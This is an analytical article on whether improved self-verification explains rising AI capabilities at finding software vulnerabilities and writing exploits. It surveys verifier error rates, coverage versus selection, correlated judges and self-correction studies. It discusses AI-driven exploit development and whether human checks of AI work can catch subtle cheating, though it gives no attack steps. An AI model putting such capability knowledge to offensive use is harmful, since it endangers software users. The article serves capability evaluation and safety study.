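# Self-verification and the growth of dangerous AI capabilities

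## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Self-verification is when a language model judges whether its own output is correct without being told the answer. The idea comes up in discussions of dangerous AI capabilities because models have quickly become much better at finding flaws in software and building attacks that exploit them. One of several explanations that fit this improvement is that the models got better mainly at checking their candidate answers, and much less at producing good ones.

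Suppose a model makes twenty attempts at a hard problem and exactly one is right. If it submits an attempt at random, it succeeds 5% of the time. If it can tell which attempt is right, it succeeds every time, with the same twenty attempts. If it can only partly tell, so that it always accepts the right attempt but also accepts one in ten of the wrong ones, and it picks at random from those it accepted, it succeeds about 44% of the time.

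Researchers call a model that produces candidate answers the generator, and whatever accepts, rejects or scores them the verifier. In self-verification, the same model does both jobs. An external check is a correctness signal from outside the model, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Real systems often use both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Copies of the model looked for possible flaws in source code and ran the program to test them. The external check for memory errors was AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access while a program runs. Anthropic then used self-verification, giving each bug report to a final copy of the model and asking it to confirm that the bug was "real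 and interesting".

Two measurements help distinguish the roles. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Selection accuracy is how often the final chosen answer is correct. In the example above, coverage is always 100%, while selection accuracy ranges from 5% to 100%. The gap can also be large in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, treats success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance of selecting it. The paper reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reaches 98% coverage on a set of mathematics problems, while majority voting over the same answers, a crude verifier that picks the most common one, stays near 43%. Drawing more attempts, reasoning for longer and checking the results all use test-time compute, which is computation spent while a model works on a task rather than during training.

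### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make software misbehave. A proof of concept is an input or short program that demonstrates the vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability to produce a concrete effect, such as running unauthorised code. A capture-the-flag task asks the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker has to carry out a long chain of steps.

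*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so an impressive capability is not necessarily dangerous. A model that reliably writes exploits fits that definition much better than one that can make an old program crash.

### Three strengths of the claim

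The modest version of the claim is that better checking has contributed to the rise in dangerous capabilities. This is hard to deny, since even a small contribution would make it true.

The strong version is that better checking accounts for most of the rise in dangerous capabilities. This version is much easier to disprove because it predicts that coverage should stay roughly flat from one generation of models to the next while selection accuracy climbs. It also predicts that an older model should come close to the newer one if it gets many attempts and an accurate outside signal picks out the right one.

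The hidden version of the claim is that checking matters a good deal but the usual tests cannot show it. Some tests do the checking for the model. Others allow only one try, so failing to produce a good answer looks the same as failing to recognise one.

The hidden version has a basis in how evaluators work. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks, with and without oracle feedback. With feedback, the model is told whether each submission is correct, and the run stops at the first success. Without it, the model is told only that its answer has been saved, and has to judge for itself whether the answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath,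 a set of very hard mathematics problems, feedback made no significant difference to success. The institute's cybersecurity data came only from runs with oracle feedback, so the study has no such comparison for cybersecurity, the field the claim is about.

Even for runs without feedback, the main scoring is lenient. It credits a run if any submission in it was correct, so a model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still passes. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

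Cybersecurity benchmarks in general also fail to measure self-verification separately. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen of them with their scoring rules. Most count success on a single attempt. A few count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds, which measures coverage but not whether the model could have identified the successful attempt. A single-attempt score does reward good checking, because an agent can draft and discard several bad attacks before it commits to one. But an agent that got the attack right immediately would receive the same score, so the score doesn't show how much checking contributed.

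If the hidden version of the claim is true, existing scores would not show it, so they can neither support nor refute it. Only experiments that vary the feedback or record which candidates a model discarded can test it.

The strong version combines findings about repeated sampling, training and security testing, and no single paper seems to argue for it. The closest published statement is Epoch AI's, which links Mythos Preview's gains to checking only for vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI judges that the model's advantages over earlier models there probably lie mostly in fewer false positives and better prioritising of what it finds, both of which are matters of checking. It also finds a large advance in exploit development but does not attribute that to checking. It traces the fewer false positives partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw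 is real. If so, better production caused some of the improvement in checking, which is the reverse of what the strong version claims.

### Other explanations for the same rise

Anthropic attributes these skills to better generation. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview for them, and they emerged from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." On this account, newer models produce better candidates because they know more and reason better. Coverage should then rise, and newer models should stay ahead even when an outside signal does all the selecting. McFadyen and colleagues found that, with oracle feedback, newer models still solved a larger share of capture-the-flag tasks and gained most on the harder ones. That is evidence against the strong version of the claim, but it isn't conclusive. The signal arrives only when the model submits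 something, and in a long attempt the model makes many smaller judgements before then.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that the models' tools improved. Carlini and colleagues say that the detector AddressSanitizer "perfectly" separates real memory bugs from imagined ones, and that all 112 bugs an earlier model reported to the makers of Firefox were genuine. If tools explain the rise, gains should be concentrated in the kinds of flaw that such detectors catch, and an older model with the same tools should do about as well as a new one. The second prediction looks doubtful. Anthropic kept the same simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) from its earlier searches, and Mythos Preview still far outdid its predecessor at writing exploits for one set of Firefox flaws. A newer model may use the same tools better, but that would be an improvement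 in the model.

More compute is perhaps the most underrated explanation. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline. It also noted that Anthropic had put up to $100 million of model usage into the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. If compute is the explanation, the difference between model generations should shrink when their budgets match. This fits the raw counts of discovered flaws well, but it fits poorly with McFadyen and colleagues' tests, where newer models did better at equal budgets.

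Persistence differs from compute. The evaluator sets the compute budget, and persistence is a model's ability to keep making progress as it uses that budget. If newer models differ from older ones mainly in persistence, the two should perform similarly on short runs, and the newer models should do better on long ones. Results on FrontierMath roughly fit this pattern, with the two oldest models levelling off early while most of the later ones keep improving. Persistence is also the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from self-verification, because an agent that works usefully for hours has to notice when an approach has failed, which is a kind of self-verification.

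Can anyone separate producing from checking cleanly enough for the argument to mean anything? To a degree. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested 27 models on locating flaws in code and, separately, on holding back when the code had already been patched. The rankings differed substantially. GPT-5.5, the best at locating flaws, was comparatively prone to raising false alarms, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano raised few. (A model that barely engages with the task also raises few, so restraint alone proves little.)

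However, training a model in one of the two skills can also improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models only to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems, and the models became about as good at solving problems as others trained directly to solve them. So higher coverage in a new model does not rule out checking as the cause, since checking during training may have improved the model's ability to solve problems.

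### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the claim's appeal comes from a feeling that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a starker example. Recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

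NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace one kind of "generation-verification gap" to this distinction. They distinguish it from a factual kind (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic kind (a reader can admire prose that they could never write). In their experiments with invented facts, models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap tended to close with further training. These results are decent evidence about recall, but little evidence about finding flaws in a large program.

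The standard objection is that the argument from NP is circular. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. For other tasks, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a one-line program that eventually halts, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wei gives more everyday examples, such as a diet that takes a minute to invent and years to test.

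In debates on AI-safety forums, defenders of easy checking reply that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject anything unclear or ask for a proof. Critics answer that someone who wants to cheat will write a program that looks fine and isn't. The checker then has to withstand every trick on every input, because the cheat needs only one that works. The dispute also matters well beyond software. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post from this debate, takes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to believe that checking solutions is generally easy, and argues that this one belief makes handing work over to AI look viable.

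Self-verification can have a problem similar to deliberate cheating, because a model that was convinced by its own mistake when writing an answer may be convinced again when checking it. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) collects related findings, including that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, and that models were worse at evaluating their own answers than at answering on three of four question-answering benchmarks.

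In security, some claims are easy to verify and others are hard. Showing that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack, but an attacker only needs to show that a particular hole exists, which can be done by running the attack. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan argues that automating exploit writing on a large scale requires an agent that can search and a verifier that is fast, accurate and works without human involvement. Heelan considers verification straightforward for exploits.

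In discovery, by contrast, checking an idea takes more resources than forming it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Checking one suspicion took 11.1 times as much of the budget as forming it, and checking took 73.8% of the budget overall. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began to check 24. It abandoned 63% of the checks it began. When the researchers planted harmless decoys that used up checking effort, five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws.

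This is a problem for the view that checking is easy, but it supports the claim. If checking had always been easy and reliable, getting better at it could not have changed much. The strong version of the claim requires checking to have been the bottleneck, and in these runs it largely was. However, much depends on how "verification" is defined. Zhang and colleagues count building a proof of concept as part of verification, whereas the exploit benchmarks treat building an attack as the thing the model has to produce. Under the benchmarks' definition, some of the 73.8% would count as generation.

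## Dividing success between finding an answer and recognising it

The chance of success is the chance that at least one candidate is correct multiplied by the chance that the verifier picks a correct one when one exists. This is true by definition for every model and task, so we can't tell from it alone how much a better verifier would help. For that, we need to know how the second factor depends on the verifier's mistakes.

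### A formula for imperfect verifiers

Iyengar derives that dependence from three numbers. The first, p, is the chance that a single candidate is correct. The true-accept rate, t, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The system draws N candidates, runs the verifier on each and submits one at random from those that pass. If none passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

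A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It passes at all, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p), since a share 1 − p of the candidates is wrong and the verifier lets a fraction f of those through. At least one of the N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and a candidate that has passed is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying these gives the chance of success:

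S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the expression in the right-hand brackets approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. More sampling cannot raise success above this ceiling, because the verifier accepts more wrong candidates along with the right ones.

Suppose that p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.10. Then a = 0.045 and s = 0.14, and with 20 candidates the system succeeds about 31% of the time. Doubling p to 0.10 raises that to 49%. Leaving the generator alone and cutting f to 0.02 raises it to 52%. Doing both gives 75%. The same changes look quite different at other values of N:

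| Candidates drawn (N) | Baseline | p doubled | f cut to 0.02 | Both | Share of the joint gain due to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 14–25% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 47–58% |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 65–75% |

With one candidate there is nothing to choose between, so f has no effect and the gain comes entirely from the better generator. Checking accounts for most of the gain when the number of candidates is unlimited.

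The last column gives ranges because the split also depends on which improvement is credited first. At N = 20, crediting the generator first gives it 18 points and leaves 26 for checking, which is 58% of the total. Crediting checking first gives it 21 points, or 47%. Neither order is more correct. The two improvements together add 44 points at N = 20, but their separate effects sum to only about 40, because a stricter verifier helps more when there are more right answers to find. With unlimited sampling, the separate effects sum to more than the joint effect. A statement such as "half of the progress came from better checking" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts and a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two improvements.

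A better generator can also improve selection, even when the verifier stays the same. In the baseline with 20 candidates, coverage is 64%, and the system picks a right answer 48% of the time when at least one candidate is right. Doubling p raises coverage to 88% and the selection rate to 56%, although the verifier's error rates have not changed, because fewer wrong candidates compete with the right ones. A researcher who saw selection improve between two generations of models could easily credit better checking for a gain that came from the generator. To separate the two skills, researchers have to measure t and f directly.

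With a perfect external check, t = 1 and f = 0, so a and s both equal p and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage. The model's own final selection then adds nothing, because the crash detector or the captured flag already identifies the successful attempt. The model must still make smaller judgements during a long attempt, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a verifier of completed outputs does not automatically help in choosing between half-finished ones.

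Real verifiers have very different error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also cites a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If these rates carried over to a task with p = 0.05, the language model would have a ceiling of 12% and the reward model a ceiling of 62%. The reward model would reject more right answers, but that does little harm when the system can generate more.

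A strict verifier lowers the success rate when the system can't generate more answers to replace those rejected. Iyengar examined an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software projects, with a language model checking its patches. When the agent had one attempt per bug, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only those that the verifier rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good patches and the agent had no others to submit. The best policy was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

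The formula assumes a random choice among accepted candidates, but many systems submit the highest-scoring candidate. Success then depends on how often that candidate is correct. Iyengar found that choosing candidates by one combined score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for AI judges that accepted or rejected candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

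### Coverage and how to measure it

Coverage needs some care as well. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Researchers draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k samples would contain at least one correct sample:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With ten samples, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50. The more obvious method, estimating p as 1/10 and computing 1 − 0.9^5, gives 0.41 and underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's coverage is the average of pass@k over its problems.

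*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) showed how much coverage can rise with repeated sampling. Gemma-2B, a small model and a very weak programmer, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time reached 43%. Test suites identified the correct samples in these experiments, so higher coverage led directly to higher scores.

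Brown and colleagues had no such check for selecting answers to mathematics word problems. Their samples on the MATH benchmark are the source of the gap between coverage and majority voting that Iyengar reports for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their own results, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage by more than 15 percentage points, but the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. These figures are the classic evidence that models find far more right answers than they can recognise.

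Coverage climbs more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and ten tries at those rarely help. In an extreme case, a model that solves half the problems 54% of the time and the rest never also averages 27%, but its coverage can't pass 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the equal-difficulty figure is always an upper limit.

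If a new model has a higher average p than an old one, it may solve the same problems more reliably, or it may solve problems that the old one never did. Given enough samples, better checking of finished candidates can make up for low reliability, but it can't help with a problem where p is zero. For example, Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 tries.

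Measured coverage can also be too high, because an answer key checks only the final answer and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and found such cases across all the models and benchmarks they tested. These cases inflated coverage more than other measures, which makes sense, since a single lucky answer among many is enough to count. Some of the apparent selection shortfall therefore comes from problems where the model produced no good solution to recognise. It is hard to say how much. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions to grade-school problems, all with correct final answers, and found over 90% of them sound, but the share may be lower for harder problems.

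### Why selection falls behind

Majority voting stalls because, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more sampling only makes it more likely to win. Bay and Yearick looked at 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of the MATH-500 problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the accuracy of majority voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting could succeed on others because the wrong answers were scattered, which let the right answer win with a small share of the votes.

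Bay and Yearick conclude that "the bottleneck is recognizing a right answer, not generating one." If that finding carried over to today's leading models, it would strongly support the idea that poor checking held them back. But it comes from a very small model, and a vote is a poor stand-in for self-verification because it counts answers without examining any of them.

With newer models, there is often much less to gain from selection. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.6-35B answered each question in a difficult part of GPQA five times. A perfect selector would have added only 3 percentage points over taking the first answer. In 87.5% of cases all five answers were identical, and in about half of all cases none of the five was right. Generation was therefore the bottleneck, at least with five tries. Using a language model to select the answer lowered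 accuracy. One version corrected the answer in 5 of the 18 cases where a better choice was available, but replaced 15 correct first answers with wrong ones.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) reports modest gains from self-verification with Gemma 4 31B. On a set of programming problems, having the model choose among five of its own solutions raised its score from 83.2% to 87.6%. On MATH-500, where it already scored 98.6%, choosing among three of its own solutions made no real difference. These benchmarks are now fairly easy, so the results don't rule out a larger shortfall on problems at the limit of what the best models can do.

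The basic identity takes the pool of candidates as given, but Tomihari and Ichikawa also fed the verifier's criticisms back to the generator, which wrote new candidates. The programming score rose a little further, to 88.9%, and some of the new candidates solved problems that every original candidate had failed. Better checking can therefore raise coverage as well as selection, provided that the model can act on the criticisms.

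The generator can also improve at a problem without a verifier for that problem. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, invent practice problems related to a hard programming task and train on them before attempting the task. The average success rate of its attempts rose by 35 percentage points, but the method failed where the model started with almost no coverage. The training still relied on checking, because a Python interpreter supplied the correct outputs for the practice problems.

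### The limit on resampling

In 2024 many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its answer passed a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why this often fails. They used the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs through far more thorough tests. Some of the accepted programs failed. In one task the program had to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they did not reveal the bug.

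If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, resampling can't raise the model's accuracy above 80%, however much computing power it uses. A strong model that gets 85% on its first try will always be ahead. Stroebl and colleagues found that this precision ceiling was below the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, for several models.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that extra attempts can make results worse when wrong submissions do serious harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for the four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation is free. Easy tasks tend to be solved early, so a program that passes only after many failures probably belongs to a hard task, where most candidates are wrong and a pass is more likely to be a mistake. Their values for Llama 3.1 8B imply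 that about 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, against 58% of those that first pass on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts re-examined accepted answers and AI judges underestimated the problem.

In 2026, Iyengar used the same kind of data to measure what share of each model's wrong programs passed the original tests. Across 17 models, the share rose steadily with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues reported that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so both findings can be true. For example, a weak model might be right 20% of the time and get 2% of its wrong programs past the tests, while a strong model might be right 90% of the time and get 30% of its wrong programs past them. If the tests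 accept every right program, about 7% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers an explanation for why strong models' mistakes are harder to detect. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a verifier can spot, while strong models make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound.

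Iyengar adds a qualification for verifiers that give scores. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The reward models had given the stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails a program.

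The rise in false positives can cancel most of the gain from a better generator. In the toy example, doubling p raised success at N = 20 from 31% to 49%, assuming f stayed at 0.10. If the better generator's mistakes are also twice as likely to pass the verifier, success rises only to 33%. A developer would then need a better verifier as well to get most of the gain, which supports a weaker form of the claim about checking. This doesn't apply where the external check has no false positives, as with a proof checker.

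### Verifiers that share the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote of several judges works well if they make independent mistakes, but in Iyengar's data most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling depends on the ratio of f to t, so extra calls help only when that ratio falls, and here the ratio rose slightly. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and somewhat more right ones, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

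A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine and gets 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

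More capable judges do not seem to solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones provided more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three strong judges alone was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

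Shared errors also limit voting among models that answer the questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% probably overstates what the models know, since one of 15 will sometimes guess correctly on a multiple-choice test.

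Self-verification is the extreme case of shared mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models what happens when a system checks each answer repeatedly with one verifier, or with several that have the same blind spots. Repeated checks remove errors that the verifier catches some of the time, but never those it accepts every time, which may be exactly the errors that the generator tends to make. A model could be excellent at finding mistakes in general and still miss most of its own, even if it has no tendency to overrate its own answers. The formula should therefore use the false-positive rate measured on the generator's own mistakes. The reward model with a 2.0% false-positive rate was tested on answers that researchers had corrupted artificially, so its real ceiling could be well below 62%.

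## How well models judge their own answers

To test how well a model judges its own answers, researchers give it questions with known solutions, then show it each of its answers and ask whether the answer is correct. The most direct measures are how often the model accepts its correct answers (the true-accept rate) and how often it accepts its wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Many studies instead report how much accuracy improves when a system acts on the model's judgements.

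Agents are harder to assess because they test and repair their work while building it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts only the checks that come after an agent's first complete solution, whether or not that solution is correct. This boundary is clear, but it excludes all earlier debugging.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of the improvement called the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers, a verifier scores them, and the system keeps or favours the ones with high scores. The gap is the accuracy after this filtering minus the accuracy before it:

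gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is average accuracy. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. In self-verification, f and g are the same model.

For a single problem and a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the precision ceiling minus the accuracy of a single answer. In the baseline example from the previous section, the ceiling was 32% and the generator was right 5% of the time, so the gap is 27 points. A negative gap means filtering makes the answers worse.

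A model that already scores 99% can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, verification adds 27 of a possible 95 points, so the relative gap is 29%.

Song and colleagues measured both the absolute and relative gaps on base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each mathematics problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. The gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B under nearly every way of asking for a judgement, although these models solved some of the problems. When models reasoned in writing and then scored the answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues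 conjecture that it rises with the logarithm of that computation, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The relative gap can rise even if checking doesn't improve, so this result doesn't prove that checking improves with scale. If the generator in the example is right 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the verifier's error rates don't change, the relative gap rises from 29% to 44%. Song and colleagues found better evidence by pairing different models. Larger verifiers produced larger gaps with the same generator, so they were better at checking. When the verifier was fixed, larger generators produced smaller gaps because their mistakes were harder to detect.

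The gain from self-checking also depended on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained much. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. On factual questions, filtering added less than one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little.

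The 2026 study of facts by Davidson and colleagues complicates that explanation. Besides their experiments with invented facts, they asked leading models about real events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time when asked directly. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. So it could recognise many scores it could not recall, and reasoning for longer did not close the gap.

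The two findings may be compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested answers proposed by someone else, whereas Song and colleagues tested the models' own answers. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject than an arbitrary wrong score. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the music charts in a given week. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later.

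### Newer models gain less from a second look

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the original answers. This is nearly the same as the generation-verification gap. Models gained less from checking themselves than from being checked by a model of another family, and models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from self-verification. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from it, while the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing.

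One possible reason is that the stronger models have already checked their answers before submitting them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model can write that it is checking without doing anything useful. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most such remarks had little effect on the final answer.

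If Lu and colleagues are right, the gap measures only the checking that a model could have done while writing but didn't. A model that caught every mistake it could while writing would have a gap of zero, as would a model that couldn't check at all. The first model's checking skill would show up as higher accuracy on a single attempt, which most people would attribute to better generation. This is the hidden version of the claim, so a shrinking gap is not good evidence against the claim.

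The same results could also be explained by stronger models being worse at detecting their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. They also found that training Qwen models to reason at length made them much better at solving problems, but also made them accept more of their own errors.

A strong model may accept its own wrong answers partly because its remaining mistakes are subtle and would fool any judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on questions about medical images, using six models and more than 122,000 judgements. It adjusts for how hard each model's errors are to catch. All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The cause could be shared blind spots or just a familiar style of answer.

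A model's confidence, measured by how strongly it favours particular words while writing, also fails to identify right answers on hard problems. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured it for GPT-OSS-120B on a set of programming problems. Right solutions had higher confidence on average overall, but on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong solutions had slightly higher confidence than right ones (9.03 against 8.79 on the paper's scale). Selection matters most on these problems because most candidates are wrong. Kong and colleagues did better by picking solutions in which confidence started low and ended high, which raised accuracy from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%.

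### Correcting answers and choosing between them

By 2023, several studies had reported that language models could find and fix their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that some of the reported gains came from oracle feedback. In those cases, the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

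Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again, for up to two rounds:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle feedback | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
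| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains with oracle feedback are less impressive than they look. The common-sense questions have five options each, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options when told it was wrong, two more guesses would have raised its accuracy to about 88%. Without feedback, every model Huang and colleagues tried became less accurate on both benchmarks, although the GPT-4 figures come from samples of only 200 questions. They also had several copies of a model debate the answer. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on the school mathematics problems, while a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

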